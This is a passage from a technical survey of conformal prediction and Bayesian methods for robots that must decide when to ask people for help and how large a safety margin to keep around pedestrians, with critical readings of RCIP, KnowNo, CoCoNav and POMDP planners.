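Each of RCIP's four propositions holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, provided the procedure certifies at least one setting. α₁ is the limit on missed actions, where the prediction set leaves out the best action for the person's true intent. αₖ is the limit on some other event, such as a request for help.

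| | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Missed actions only | Proposition 1: at most α₁ | Proposition 3: at most α₁ of episodes |
| Other events as well | Proposition 2: at most α₁ and αₖ | Proposition 4: at most α₁ and αₖ + α₁ |

Proposition 3 applies KnowNo's lowest-score argument to pooled action scores. Proposition 2 has no counterpart in KnowNo. It addresses the user's complaint by limiting how often the robot asks as well as how often it misses.

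The extra α₁ in Proposition 4 arises because calibration uses only histories where the robot has always acted correctly. On those histories, the engineer can count how often the robot would ask. After a mistake, those counts no longer apply, and the robot might ask at every remaining step. The proof therefore treats every episode with a miss as one in which the other event also happens. This is conservative, because the robot leaves the calibrated histories only if it misses *and* does not ask. If it asks, the person's answer lets it continue correctly.

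To keep the total help rate within a chosen limit, the engineer must subtract the miss limit, α₁, from that limit and calibrate the help rate to the remainder. With a 15% limit on misses and a 40% limit on episodes with questions, the engineer must certify the help rate at 25%. If the limit on questions is no larger than the limit on misses, nothing remains, and no calibration record can certify a risk limit of zero. Lidard and colleagues illustrate their method with a user who accepts failures in 20% of tasks and will help in at most 10%. RCIP could certify that combination for a one-step task, but this argument could never justify certifying it for a task with several steps.

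Even where certification is possible in principle, the data may not support it. In the hallway task described below, Lidard and colleagues varied both limits and counted the certified settings. The count fell as the limits tightened, reaching zero at strict combinations. A count of zero is useful to an engineer because it comes before deployment. It means either that this predictor cannot deliver both low errors and few questions, or that 400 episodes are too few to show that it can. With 20 starting points and δ = 0.01, even 400 perfect episodes cannot certify a limit below about 1.9%.

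### Does the printed test deliver the guarantee?

The equations in the published paper differ from *Learn then Test* in two places. One is the formula for the p-value, which takes the larger of the empirical risk and the limit, where the original takes the smaller. Read literally, the formula would give a p-value near zero to a robot that fails half the time, and the method would certify that robot. This must be a misprint, because the reported success rates would otherwise make no sense.

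The other, less obvious difference is that the rule Lidard and colleagues print accepts *every* setting whose p-value is at most δ divided by the number of starting points, without stopping at the first failure. The guarantee of Angelopoulos and colleagues and the proof in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) both depend on that stop. Without it, if 10,000 settings are each tested at a level of 0.0005 (δ = 0.01 divided by 20 starting points), their error probabilities add up to 5, which is too large to give any guarantee.

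For the two risks that RCIP controls, however, the omission is probably harmless. At a given temperature, raising the threshold can only remove actions from the set, so misses can only become more common and questions rarer, both in the true rates and in the calibration data. If the rule wrongly accepts a threshold that misses too often, it must also have accepted the lowest such threshold, whose miss rate in the calibration data is no higher. The same holds for questions, starting from the highest threshold that asks too often. The procedure can therefore go wrong only through an error on one of two fixed tests per temperature, or ten tests for five temperatures. Each test has an error probability of at most δ divided by the number of starting points. With ten or more starting points, the total stays within δ, and Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest about 20. This argument would fail for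 a loss that could both rise and fall with the threshold, and the engineer would then need the stopping condition.

### The experiments

Lidard and colleagues tested RCIP on four tasks, using 400 calibration episodes per task and δ = 0.01. Two of the tasks used simulated people.

In *hallway navigation*, two simulated cars must swap ends of a room through five parallel hallways, each wide enough for one car. The person picks a hallway at random without announcing it, and the robot predicts the choice ten times per episode. In *social navigation*, also simulated, a four-legged robot accompanies a person who walks around a house fetching objects and picks a new one six times per episode. The robot must stay at least a metre away. *Open-category sorting* is the carrot task on a real arm, with GPT-4V as the predictor. In *bimanual sorting*, two real arms take an object from a person who gives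 a vague instruction such as "sort the object". There are five bins, and each of the 31 possible intents is a different combination of bins that the person might accept.

The table gives shares of episodes. Its KnowNo column is for a version that Lidard and colleagues adapted to the fixed list of intents. The limit on misses was 15% for the navigation tasks and 25% for sorting.

| Task | RCIP: success / help | KnowNo: success / help | Success without help |
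|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway navigation | 0.86 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Social navigation | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Open-category sorting | 0.76 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Bimanual sorting | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.40 |

In the hallway, RCIP asked for help in 27% of episodes and KnowNo in 58%. Lidard and colleagues describe this as 31% less help, but the difference is 31 percentage points, or 53% in relative terms. Their headline range of 8% to 58% less help is also in percentage points. An earlier version of the paper gave 5% to 30%. The reductions are large in simulation but modest on real arms, where the robot still asked in more than four out of five episodes.

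Better predictors reduce the need for questions. Lidard and colleagues repeated the hallway task with three predictors. With the weakest, the robot succeeded in 59% of episodes without help; with RCIP, it asked for help in 27% of episodes and succeeded in 86%. With the second predictor, it succeeded in 68% without help; with RCIP, it asked in 4% and succeeded in 87%. With the best predictor, it succeeded in every episode with or without RCIP, and RCIP never asked for help. An engineer can therefore switch to a better predictor, recalibrate, and have the robot ask fewer questions at the same error limit.

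The success rates in the table lie within about two percentage points of the targets, whereas a certificate with δ = 0.01 normally leaves a wider margin. With 20 starting points and a 15% limit on the miss rate, a setting is certified only if it misses at most 35 times in 400, so a certified robot should succeed about 91% of the time. The margin in the table is probably narrower because Lidard and colleagues held the miss rate equal across methods to compare their help rates. If so, a robot using a certified setting would probably succeed more often than the table suggests, but also ask for help more often.

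"Success" also seems to mean that the set contained the right action, whether or not the robot asked. Bimanual sorting has only one step, and RCIP asked in 85% of cases, so it acted alone or stopped in at most 15%. Yet 25% of cases count as failures, so the robot must have asked and still been counted as failing in at least 10% of all cases. Under RCIP's rule, the person's answer would have corrected these failures. If the person can name any intent on the list, planning errors would therefore be rarer than the failures reported in the table.

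### A robot that improved without asking

The social navigation result is the best in the table and the hardest to explain. RCIP raised success from 61% to 86% with a help rate that rounded to zero. If a robot acts on its top guess whenever it does not ask, it can beat a robot that never asks only in the episodes where it does ask, so its gain in success cannot exceed its help rate. The hallway result is right at this limit, with a gain of 27 points and a help rate of 27%, which would require that the unaided robot would have failed in every episode where RCIP asked. The social navigation gain exceeds the limit by 25 points. The second hallway predictor also exceeds it, with a gain of 19 points and a help rate of 4%.

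RCIP must therefore have chosen different actions from the baseline when it acted alone. Changing the temperature does not change which intent ranks first, but it can change which action has the highest pooled score. Suppose the person may want window spray from the supply closet, scored 0.40, or one of two kitchen items, soup and crackers, scored 0.30 each. The spray is the top intent, but the kitchen's pooled score is 0.60, so the robot should go there. At a quarter of the temperature, the scores become 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19, and the closet leads. A search over temperatures can find the value at which pooled scores rank actions best. Lidard and colleagues attribute the result to temperature scaling combined with several intents sharing one action.

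This explanation works only under the definition that uses pooled scores alone. Under the main definition, any nonempty set includes the action for the top intent. A robot that never asks would then follow its top intent or stop, so it could not beat a baseline that follows the same intent. The comparison does not include a robot that never asks but uses the pooled scores at the temperature RCIP selected, which would settle the matter. If that robot also succeeded in 86% of episodes, the success would be due to a better way of choosing actions, and the result would not be evidence about when to ask. A planner with a belief over intents would also add up the probabilities of intents that call for the same action.

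An earlier workshop paper by Lidard and colleagues gives another reason for caution. On a similar task in the same simulator, it reported a help rate of 34% for RCIP and 48% for KnowNo, and the robot succeeded 73% of the time without help. In the later version, the unaided robot did worse and RCIP stopped asking for help, so the result appears sensitive to the task setup.

### What "cumulative loss" would require

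On the conference's page for the paper, Lidard and colleagues repeat their promise of a guarantee on cumulative loss. The four propositions, however, bound the probability that the set leaves out the best action at some step and the probability that the robot asks, not the sum of costs that the planner minimises. Proposition 4 explicitly assumes that each loss is 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise.

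Two systems can have similar episode success rates, the event that the propositions control, and still differ in how many errors they make. In the published social navigation results, RCIP succeeded in 86% of episodes without asking anything, and KnowNo succeeded in 88%. But RCIP got 90% of steps right and KnowNo 95%, which over six steps is 0.6 wrong steps per episode for RCIP and 0.3 for KnowNo. RCIP made twice as many errors because its failed episodes went wrong at most of their steps. A user who minds each collision or each trip to the wrong room would care about the number of errors.

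A crude bound on the sum follows from the reasoning behind Proposition 4. Let c be the expected cost on histories where the robot always acts correctly, and C the largest cost that an episode can have. If costs are never negative, the expected cost in use is at most c + α₁C. For a hypothetical task with c = 20 and C = 200, a 15% limit on misses gives a bound of 20 + 0.15 × 200 = 50. The engineer would also have to certify c from calibration data. The bound is loose because it assigns the maximum cost to every miss. Tightening it would require episodes that continue after the robot's mistakes, which calibration on correct histories does not produce.

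### Right plan, failed action

The propositions cover the choice of action and assume that the robot can carry it out. Lidard and colleagues tested this assumption on 30 cases of bimanual sorting. RCIP's planned success rate was 75%, but it completed the task in 67% of cases. With so few cases the drop could be chance, but success also dropped for the other methods, from 75% to 60% for KnowNo and from 40% to 27% for the robot without help. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen experiment with KnowNo, the plan was right in 87% of cases, above the 85% target, but the robot finished the task in only 76%.

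The robot could close this gap by asking more questions, but it would need to ask many more. If the kitchen robot completes about 87% of correctly planned tasks (0.76/0.87), it needs the right plan 97% of the time to finish 85% of all tasks. The engineer could instead calibrate on executed tasks and count a dropped bowl as a loss. But even with perfect plans, the robot would fail about 50 times in 400 episodes, more than the 43 failures that a 15% limit allows, so the procedure would correctly certify nothing for this robot. Both groups propose to include execution failures in future calibration.

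### Later work on asking less

Later methods have mostly kept the conformal guarantee and tried to improve the scores it uses. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that conformal prediction yields smaller sets. KnowNo uses the model without fine-tuning, and training a model only to predict text does not optimize it to produce single-option sets. In CoFineLLM's experiments, the fine-tuned planner had smaller sets and a lower help rate than the baselines. Fine-tuning is less convenient than KnowNo's approach because the engineer needs access to the model's weights and must calibrate on episodes not used in training.

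*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses robots that choose among motions proposed by a learned policy. A network called a world model predicts what the robot's cameras would see during each motion, and a vision-language model describes the outcome in words and judges it. The vision-language model's raw scores are often overconfident, so conformal prediction produces large sets and the robot asks too many questions. To fix this, the method scores separately how probable each hidden intent is given the instruction and how well each motion would serve that intent.

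Suppose someone asks the robot to insert a block into "the hole", but there are two holes, each with probability 0.5 of being the one they mean. The robot has one motion for each hole. If each motion would succeed at its hole with probability 0.9, both score 0.45, and asking which hole the person means would resolve the ambiguity. If each would succeed with probability only 0.1, both score 0.05, and asking wouldn't help because the robot would probably fail either way. A softmax over the two motions would give 0.5 each in both situations and hide the difference. With the split scores, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* reports high coverage at a lower help rate.

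The guarantee depends on the same conditions even when the scores improve. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) credits KnowNo with replacing an uncalibrated confidence threshold by a statistical rule for asking for help, and notes that its guarantee is marginal and assumes exchangeable calibration and test cases.

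## Calibrating safety margins and adjusting them online

A delivery robot on a crowded pavement cannot ask every pedestrian where they are going, so it has to be cautious by keeping a larger distance or driving more slowly. Calibration can set how much distance the robot adds or how much it slows down, much as it set when KnowNo and RCIP ask questions. Some methods use recordings of people walking to fix a margin before deployment. Others keep adjusting the margin while the robot drives and give a different kind of guarantee.

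### Regions around predicted paths

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) calibrates the errors of a neural network that predicts where pedestrians will walk. For each recorded walk, the engineer measures the distance between the predicted and the actual position. These distances are the scores in split conformal prediction, and the cut-off becomes the radius of a circle around each predicted position. If the radius is 0.3 m and the robot must stay 0.5 m away from people, staying 0.8 m from the predicted position is enough whenever the person is inside the circle.

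A circle with 95% coverage is valid for only one time step. Lindemann and colleagues extend the guarantee to a whole drive with the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a 5% limit over 20 steps, each circle may miss with a probability of at most 0.25%. With 400 recorded walks, the recipe takes the 400th smallest error at each step (401 × 0.9975, rounded up), which is the largest in the data. With fewer than 399 walks, no finite circle could guarantee this limit, and a 60-step drive would need at least 1,199 walks.

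An alternative to the union bound is to give each walk a single score, as KnowNo does with its lowest confidence in an episode. Since predictions get worse further ahead, the engineer first divides each error by the typical error at that step, estimated from separate data. The score is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the typical errors one, two and three seconds ahead are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 m. A walk with errors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 m has ratios of 1, 1.5 and 1, so its score is 1.5. With 400 walks and a 5% limit, the cut-off is the 381st smallest score. If that is 2, the circles have radii of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 m, and the 5% limit covers all three moments together. The 19 worst walks don't affect the radii, whereas with the union bound over 20 steps a single extreme walk can determine them.

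The union bound is also stricter than necessary when errors cluster in the same walks. Lindemann and colleagues tested it with three simulated pedestrians, 2,000 calibration walks and a 5% limit on the miss rate over 20 steps. The circles contained all three pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test cases, a miss rate of 0.4%.

Their robot uses model predictive control, which means it plans a path, carries out the first step, then predicts and plans again. This makes the circles less restrictive. Each executed step relies only on the newest forecast, so the guarantee needs only the small one-step-ahead circles to hold. In the same simulation, replanning cut the average path cost from 414 to 367 compared with committing to the first plan.

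They also drove a simulated car through an intersection with four pedestrians and violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs. This agrees with the 5% limit but doesn't quite test the theorem. The drive lasted 60 planning steps, but with only 1,500 calibration walks they divided the 5% by 30 rather than 60, so the union bound over the whole drive gives 10%. They also let the planner violate the distance constraint for a penalty so that it would always find a path, while the theorem assumes a planner that satisfies every constraint at every step. The theorem also assumes that the car's movements don't change how people walk.

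### Regions around a moving body

A robot arm that shares a workbench with a person must predict where the person's hands and head will be, and a circle on the floor is too crude for that. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) predict the position of each of the person's joints from two camera images and put a calibrated sphere around it. Their calibration score is the prediction error divided by the network's own uncertainty estimate, so the spheres grow when, for example, the person's arm is partly hidden.

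Thumm and colleagues calibrate each joint at each future moment separately, so the guarantee for one sphere does not cover the whole body. With 15 joints and 10 future moments there are 150 spheres, and a miss rate of 0.01% for each could add up to 1.5% per predicted motion. They also tried a single cut-off for the largest score across all joints and moments, which avoids this problem.

The spheres feed into an existing safety system called SARA shield. At each control step, it checks a path on which the robot follows its plan for one step and then brakes to a standstill. The robot takes the step only if this path stays clear of the space the person could occupy. Otherwise, it continues along the last path that passed the check, which also ends in a standstill.

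Older systems of this type assume that a person may move in any direction at up to 2 m/s. Thumm and colleagues' calibrated sets were 7.6 times smaller by volume. They also estimated, with 99.999% confidence, that the probability of a dangerous failure is no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is just within the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour for the safety level that is the usual target for collaborative robots. They point out that meeting this limit is necessary but not sufficient for certification. The estimate depends heavily on exposure, because the person in their test distribution spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If failures scale with time spent there, the bound for a person who works beside the robot for the full hour would rise to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, well over the limit.

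### Calibrating a safety value

Some prediction errors are more dangerous than others. A pedestrian who veers sideways may leave the circle without getting any closer to the robot. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta et al., 2026) therefore calibrates errors in a number that measures safety more directly.

This number comes from a *control barrier function*, a function h of the robot's and the person's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. In their experiments h = d² − 1, where d is the distance in metres, so the safe states are those at least a metre apart. A controller keeps the robot safe by limiting how fast h may fall, with a stricter limit as h approaches zero. Here h may fall at a rate of at most h itself, so it can shrink towards zero but never cross it. Ignoring a small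 correction for the time between control updates, the condition is that

B = dh/dt + h ≥ 0.

If the two move head-on toward each other at a combined speed v, then dh/dt = −2dv and B = d² − 1 − 2dv. At a distance of 2 m, B = 3 − 4v, so they may approach each other at up to 0.75 m/s. At 1.5 m the limit is about 0.42 m/s, and at 1 m it is zero.

The robot doesn't know how the person is about to move, so it can only predict B. It leaves room for error by requiring this prediction to be at least some margin m instead of zero. A margin of 1 lowers the speed limit at 2 meters from 0.75 to 0.5 m/s. A *safety filter* then changes the command from the robot's ordinary controller as little as possible to satisfy the condition.

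Gonzales and colleagues use conformal risk control to set the margin m. They define the loss as the amount by which the error in B exceeds m, and choose the smallest m that keeps the expected loss within 0.01. Because successive steps of one drive are not exchangeable, they use a version of the method that weights the calibration steps unequally and adds a term to the bound for the remaining dependence. They acknowledge that this term is hard to compute in practice.

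To get from an expected loss of 0.01 to a 99% chance of safety, the proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean 0.01 exceeds x with probability at most 0.01/x. Setting this bound to 1% gives x = 1, so the robot must add 1 to its margin. In the head-on example, that addition alone would make the robot back away from anyone nearer than 1.41 metres. The theorem includes the added 1, but the filter that Gonzales and colleagues describe for use on the robot applies only m.

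The theorem also covers only one time step. The head-on runs last 80 steps, and a 1% chance of failure at each step could add up to 80%. To limit the whole run to 1% by the union bound, the engineer would have to add 80 to the margin, and the robot could then hold its distance only from people at least 9 m away. Lowering the limit on the expected loss would reduce the amount added but increase m.

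A single margin for all situations makes the robot too cautious, so Gonzales and colleagues adjust the margin to the context. They simulate many encounters, compute the calibrated margin for each time step, and train a small neural network to predict that margin from the positions, the distance and the predicted B. The network then sets the robot's margin at every step, but its output only estimates a calibrated margin and has no guarantee of its own. They acknowledge that the robot missed its 99% target and attribute the miss to the network's imperfect estimates.

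The results are still much better than without a margin. The table shows percentages from 100 head-on runs and 500 runs in crowds. In the crowd runs, a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians controlled the simulated people.

| Method | Head-on: collisions / goal reached | Crowd: collisions / goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function, no margin | 16 / 100 | 38.8 / 96.4 |
| Fixed margin | 0 / 14 | 10.2 / 31.6 |
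| Adjusted margin | 2 / 78 | 3.0 / 84.8 |

The adjusted margin prevented most of the collisions but moderately reduced the number of completed trips, while the fixed margin often kept the robot from reaching its goal. All of these runs were simulations in which the pedestrians did not respond to the robot.

### Learning from the last step

The network in this system was trained on old data and does not adjust when people start to behave differently. *Adaptive conformal prediction* responds to such changes by recalibrating from the errors the robot measures as it moves. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use it in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* to set the regions around predicted positions without a recorded calibration set.

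The robot keeps an adjustable miss level αₜ and chooses the radius that a share 1 − αₜ of its past errors stayed below. After each step it checks whether the last region contained the person and updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With a 5% limit and η = 0.02, a miss lowers the level from 5% to 3.1%, so the radius moves from about the 95th percentile of past errors to the 97th. Each hit then raises the level by 0.1 percentage points, and it takes 19 hits to undo one miss. Three misses in a row push the level below zero. The theory then calls for an infinite region, in place of which Dixit and colleagues use the largest error that is physically possible.

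The probability of staying safe, averaged over T steps, is at least 1 − α − (α₁ + η)/(Tη), where α₁ is the initial level. If α and α₁ are both 5% and η is 0.02, the bound is 91.5% after 100 steps and 94.65% after 1,000. The bound holds even if people change how they move, but only if the planner finds a path outside the regions at every step.

This last condition often failed in the experiments. Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each risk limit. At a 2.5% limit, the adaptive planner found a solution in 83.8% of runs and avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those, or about 83% of all runs. A planner that assumed normally distributed errors found a solution in 97.1% of runs and always avoided the frisbee. The adaptive planner let the drone fly closer, with an average minimum distance of 2.9 against 5.3, but its regions sometimes grew so suddenly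 that no path remained.

### Conformal decision theory

Adaptive regions can also grow for reasons irrelevant to the robot's safety. If a pedestrian on the far side of a square turns unexpectedly, the regions expand around everyone and may block a robot that was never near that person. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) avoid this by adjusting the robot's decisions directly.

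Let bₜ be the robot's boldness at step t, for instance how little weight it gives to keeping its distance, and let ℓₜ be its loss at that step, between 0 and 1. The update has the same form as before:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + η(α − ℓₜ).

A loss above α makes the robot more cautious, and a lower one makes it bolder. Adding up the first t updates and rearranging gives

ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ = αt + (b₁ − bₜ₊₁)/η.

This is arithmetic and involves no probability. The cumulative loss can far exceed αt only if boldness has fallen a lot, so bounding the loss requires a lower bound on boldness.

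A safe fallback provides the floor. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that there is some level b_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever boldness stays at or below b_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most α. K allows for the time a robot needs to brake. Boldness falls by at most η per step, so to drop below b_safe − Kη for the first time it would have to spend the previous K steps below b_safe. But over those steps the average loss is at most α, so boldness ends no lower than it began. It therefore never drops below b_safe − Kη, and

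ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ ≤ αt + (b₁ − b_safe)/η + K.

Suppose a robot incurs a loss of 1 whenever it comes within a metre of someone, with α = 5%, η = 0.1, b₁ = 1, b_safe = 0 and K = 3. A close pass lowers its boldness from 1 to 0.905, and each step without one raises it by 0.005. The bound allows at most 0.05t + 13 close passes in t steps, which is 18 in the first 100 steps (an average of 18%), 63 in the first 1,000 (6.3%) and 513 in the first 10,000 (5.1%). If the robot had started at b_safe, the 13 in the bound would be 3.

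Boldness also keeps growing during long quiet periods, perhaps too much. After 10,000 steps without a close pass, it would be 51, and it would take more than 500 close passes in a row to bring it back to 1. An engineer can prevent this by capping boldness at 1. The bound still holds because the cap only removes credit for past good behaviour, and it then applies to any stretch of t steps, including one that starts after a long quiet period.

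The fallback assumption is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Lekeufack and colleagues observed that pedestrians sometimes walk into a robot that has stopped because its regions left it no path. This may also explain why the fixed margin led to more collisions than the adjusted one in Gonzales and colleagues' crowd simulations. If people bump into a stationary robot in 8% of steps and the limit is 5%, the robot can't meet the limit however cautious it is, and the adjustment keeps lowering boldness indefinitely.

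Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method by having a simulated robot navigate through a recording of pedestrians crossing a busy area. They set a target of 2 m for the average distance to the nearest person. At three of four step sizes, the robot crossed without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds, while adaptive conformal prediction took at least 24.7 seconds and never qualified as safe. At the smallest step size, the robot collided with someone even though its average distance in that run was 3.3 m, well above the target.

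### A probability for the next drive, or an average over all of them

A 5% limit means different things for the calibrated circles of Lindemann and colleagues and the update of Lekeufack and colleagues. With the circles, each drive, including the first, has at least a 95% chance of going without a violation, provided people behave like those in the recordings. The update makes no assumption about people apart from the fallback, so its bound holds even during a festival or a snowstorm, or when a crowd tries to trip the robot up. However, this bound does not limit the risk on any particular drive.

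A robot could even meet a limit on average loss without observing people. If it never has a loss while stationary, it could stand still for 19 of every 20 steps and drive blindly on the twentieth, and its average loss would be at most 5%. Using past outcomes to adjust the robot's caution, as the update does, should work much better, but the theorem does not show that it does.

It also matters whether the limit applies to steps or to drives. At ten decisions per second, violations in 5% of steps average one every two seconds. An engineer may instead want violations in at most 5% of drives. If each drive has 20 steps and each bad drive contains a single violating step, the limit per step must be 0.25%. The initial allowance of 13 violations then equals the number this limit permits over 5,200 steps, or 260 drives.

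The owner of an assembly-line robot that sometimes drops parts often cares about such an average, because each dropped part costs about the same and the line runs all day. Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated this case, and their method held the rate of failed grasps to its 5% target by adjusting the conveyor belt's speed. An average is less adequate for a vehicle that could hit people, because a good average over the following year does little for someone hit on the first day.

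*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the update from conformal decision theory to barrier functions. Gonzales and colleagues object that this bounds only the average violation over time, whereas their own theorem gives a probability at each step. The objection is fair, but that probability relies on a dependence term that is hard to compute and on an addition to the margin that their filter omits. For a crowd that changes during the day, the weaker bound on the average may be the one an engineer can achieve in practice.

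### CoCoNav

Dixit and colleagues' drone stopped because its planner could find no path outside the calibrated regions. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system that adjusts the regions online, using both the latest error and the accumulated excess of misses, and separates planning from checking.

1. A planner proposes a path, treating the regions as a penalty rather than a hard constraint, so that a large region does not leave it without a solution.
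2. A second program checks whether the path stays outside the regions at every step.
3. If the path fails, the program checks a short list of manoeuvres, such as holding still, slowing down and turning while braking.
4. If none of these passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

Under the guarantee, the share of steps in which the robot gets too close to someone is at most the sum of α, a term that shrinks over time, the share of steps in which the robot failed to track a nearby person, and the share in which no action passed the check. Because the bound includes this last share, Guo and colleagues do not have to assume that a safe fallback always exists. The shrinking term falls only about as fast as 1/ln T over T steps. With their saturation constant set to 1, it is about 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 11 after a million, though a smaller constant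 would reduce it.

In simulation, CoCoNav reached the goal in 83 of 90 trials and collided in two. The trials took place in an area of 10 by 10 metres, with ten for each combination of 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians and three patterns of movement. Against an oncoming flow of eight people, CoCoNav needed about 39 seconds, while a planner based on Dixit and colleagues' method took about 102 and never arrived within the time limit. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a collision rate, because a robot with a true rate of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of completing all ten without a collision. In a separate comparison with eight pedestrians moving in all directions, CoCoNav collided in 20% of trials, against 10% in the main results for the same setting.

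That comparison also tested the parts of the system. Without the check, the robot took 26.8 seconds and came within 0.52 m of people on average. The check increased this distance to 0.56 m and the time to 28.8 seconds. When the planner instead enforced the regions through very high penalties, the distance rose to 0.65 m, but the trip took 46.8 seconds. The accumulated-error part of the calibration reduced errors in forecasts 12 steps ahead but made almost no difference to those one step ahead, which are the only forecasts the guarantee depends on.

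Guo and colleagues also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot but do not report collision or success rates for it. For the simulations, they do not report how often the robot lost track of someone or how often it had no certified action. An engineer needs both of these rates to work out what the bound guarantees, and both are likely to rise as the crowd gets denser.

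## The Bayesian position: keep a belief over intents and minimise expected cost

The calibrated methods above set a threshold or margin so that errors stay within a limit over many episodes or steps. A Bayesian planner instead treats the person's intent as a hidden state and, in each situation, chooses the actions with the lowest expected cumulative cost under its current belief about that state.

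Suppose the carrot's scores of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08 for vegetables, orange things and toys are correct probabilities, and a wrong bin costs 10. Guessing "vegetables" is wrong with probability 0.45, so its expected cost is 4.5. If the person would truthfully name the right bin, the robot should ask whenever the question costs less than 4.5. The amount by which an answer lowers the expected cost is its *value of information*. A question is worth less if its answer can leave the robot unsure. If the robot asks only "Is it the vegetable bin?", a "no" raises the probability of orange things to 0.37/0.45, or 82%, and guessing that bin has an expected cost of 1.8. The person says "no" 45% of the time, so the question lowers the expected cost from 4.5 to 0.8 and is worth 3.7.

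Some errors can also be worse than others. Suppose the contents of the vegetable bin go straight into a soup, so wrongly putting a carrot in that bin costs 20, while wrongly putting it in another bin costs only 5. The vegetable bin then has an expected cost of 0.45 × 20 = 9, and the orange bin 0.63 × 5 = 3.15. The robot should choose the orange bin even though the vegetable bin is more likely to be correct, and ask only if a question costs less than 3.15. A calibrated threshold can't make this choice because it determines only which options remain. Conformal risk control accepts a loss that weights errors differently, but it uses those weights to set one threshold for every case.

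### How an observation changes the belief

To learn from what a person does, the robot needs to know how probable each action would be under each intent. A common choice is the *noisily rational* model, which Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write as

P(u | x; β, g) = exp(β·Q(x, u; g)) / Σ exp(β·Q(x, u′; g)),

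where the sum runs over all actions u′ the person could take. Q measures how well action u in state x serves a person with goal g, for example as minus the length of the path that begins with u and ends at g. This is the softmax again, and β acts like the inverse of a temperature. At β = 0 the person picks actions at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best one. After the robot observes action u, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

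b′(g) = P(u | x; β, g)·b(g) / Σ P(u | x; β, g′)·b(g′).

Say the person's hand starts to move towards the orange bin. Let Q be 0 for a movement towards the intended bin and −1 for a movement towards either of the others, with β = 2. The movement has a probability of 0.79 if the person wants the orange bin and 0.11 if they want another. Multiplying these probabilities by the old belief and rescaling gives a new belief of 0.16 for vegetables, 0.81 for orange things and 0.02 for toys. Guessing the orange bin now has an expected cost of 1.9, so a robot with a cost of 2 for asking would have asked before the movement but now acts. With β = 0.5, which assumes that people act less purposefully, the same movement raises orange things only to 0.49, and the robot still asks.

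### Planning with a hidden state

A robot that acts many times must also consider what it will learn later. The standard framework is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, some parts of which the robot can't observe; a set of actions; a set of observations; the probability of each next state given the current state and action; the probability of each observation given the state; a cost for each step; and a discount factor γ, which gives later costs less weight. If V(b) is the lowest expected total cost that the robot can achieve from belief b, then

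V(b) = min over a of { C(b, a) + γ·Σ P(z | b, a)·V(b′) },

where C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a, and the sum runs over the observations z that might follow, each leading to its own updated belief b′.

Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) show in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* why a planner needs to consider how its belief may change. In their example, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian who will stay on the pavement with probability 0.51 and cross with probability 0.49. A planner that assumes the more probable intent accelerates. When the pedestrian then turns towards the road, the probability of crossing rises to 0.65, but the vehicle is already moving too fast to stop.

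An example with invented costs shows how a POMDP planner avoids this. Accelerating has a cost of 0 if the pedestrian stays and 100 if they cross, so its expected cost is 0.49 × 100 = 49. Braking now has a cost of 5 in either case. Holding the current speed for a second has a cost of 1 and reveals the intent. The vehicle then needs to brake only if the pedestrian crosses, so the expected total is 1 + 0.49 × 5 = 3.45, and the POMDP planner holds its speed. A planner that ignored future observations would assume that it must brake after that second anyway, for a total of 6, so it would brake immediately.

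This kind of planning takes a lot of computation because the tree of possible futures branches on every action and every observation. With three actions, ten possible observations and five steps, the last level has about 24 million beliefs. Bai and colleagues use an algorithm called DESPOT, which follows only a fixed number of sampled futures, so with 500 samples the last level would have at most about 120,000 beliefs. They ran their POMDP planner three times a second on a robot golf cart in a university plaza, where it controlled the speed and a separate program steered. An earlier planner, from *Intention-Aware Motion Planning* by Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, used a finite set of intentions with a motion model for each and computed its policy in advance. According to Bai and colleagues, it also had to treat each pedestrian separately and take the most conservative of the resulting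 actions.

The designer has to assign a numerical cost to harm. *PORCA* (2018), a later planner for driving among pedestrians, sets the cost of a collision at speed v to 1000 × (v² + 0.5), which gives 4,500 at a speed of 2 and 500 at a standstill. These numbers determine how much delay the vehicle accepts to avoid a given probability of collision. Setting a risk limit requires a similar judgement, but users can check the limit against a count of failures, whereas few people could say whether 4,500 is the right cost for a collision.

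### Actions that reveal intent

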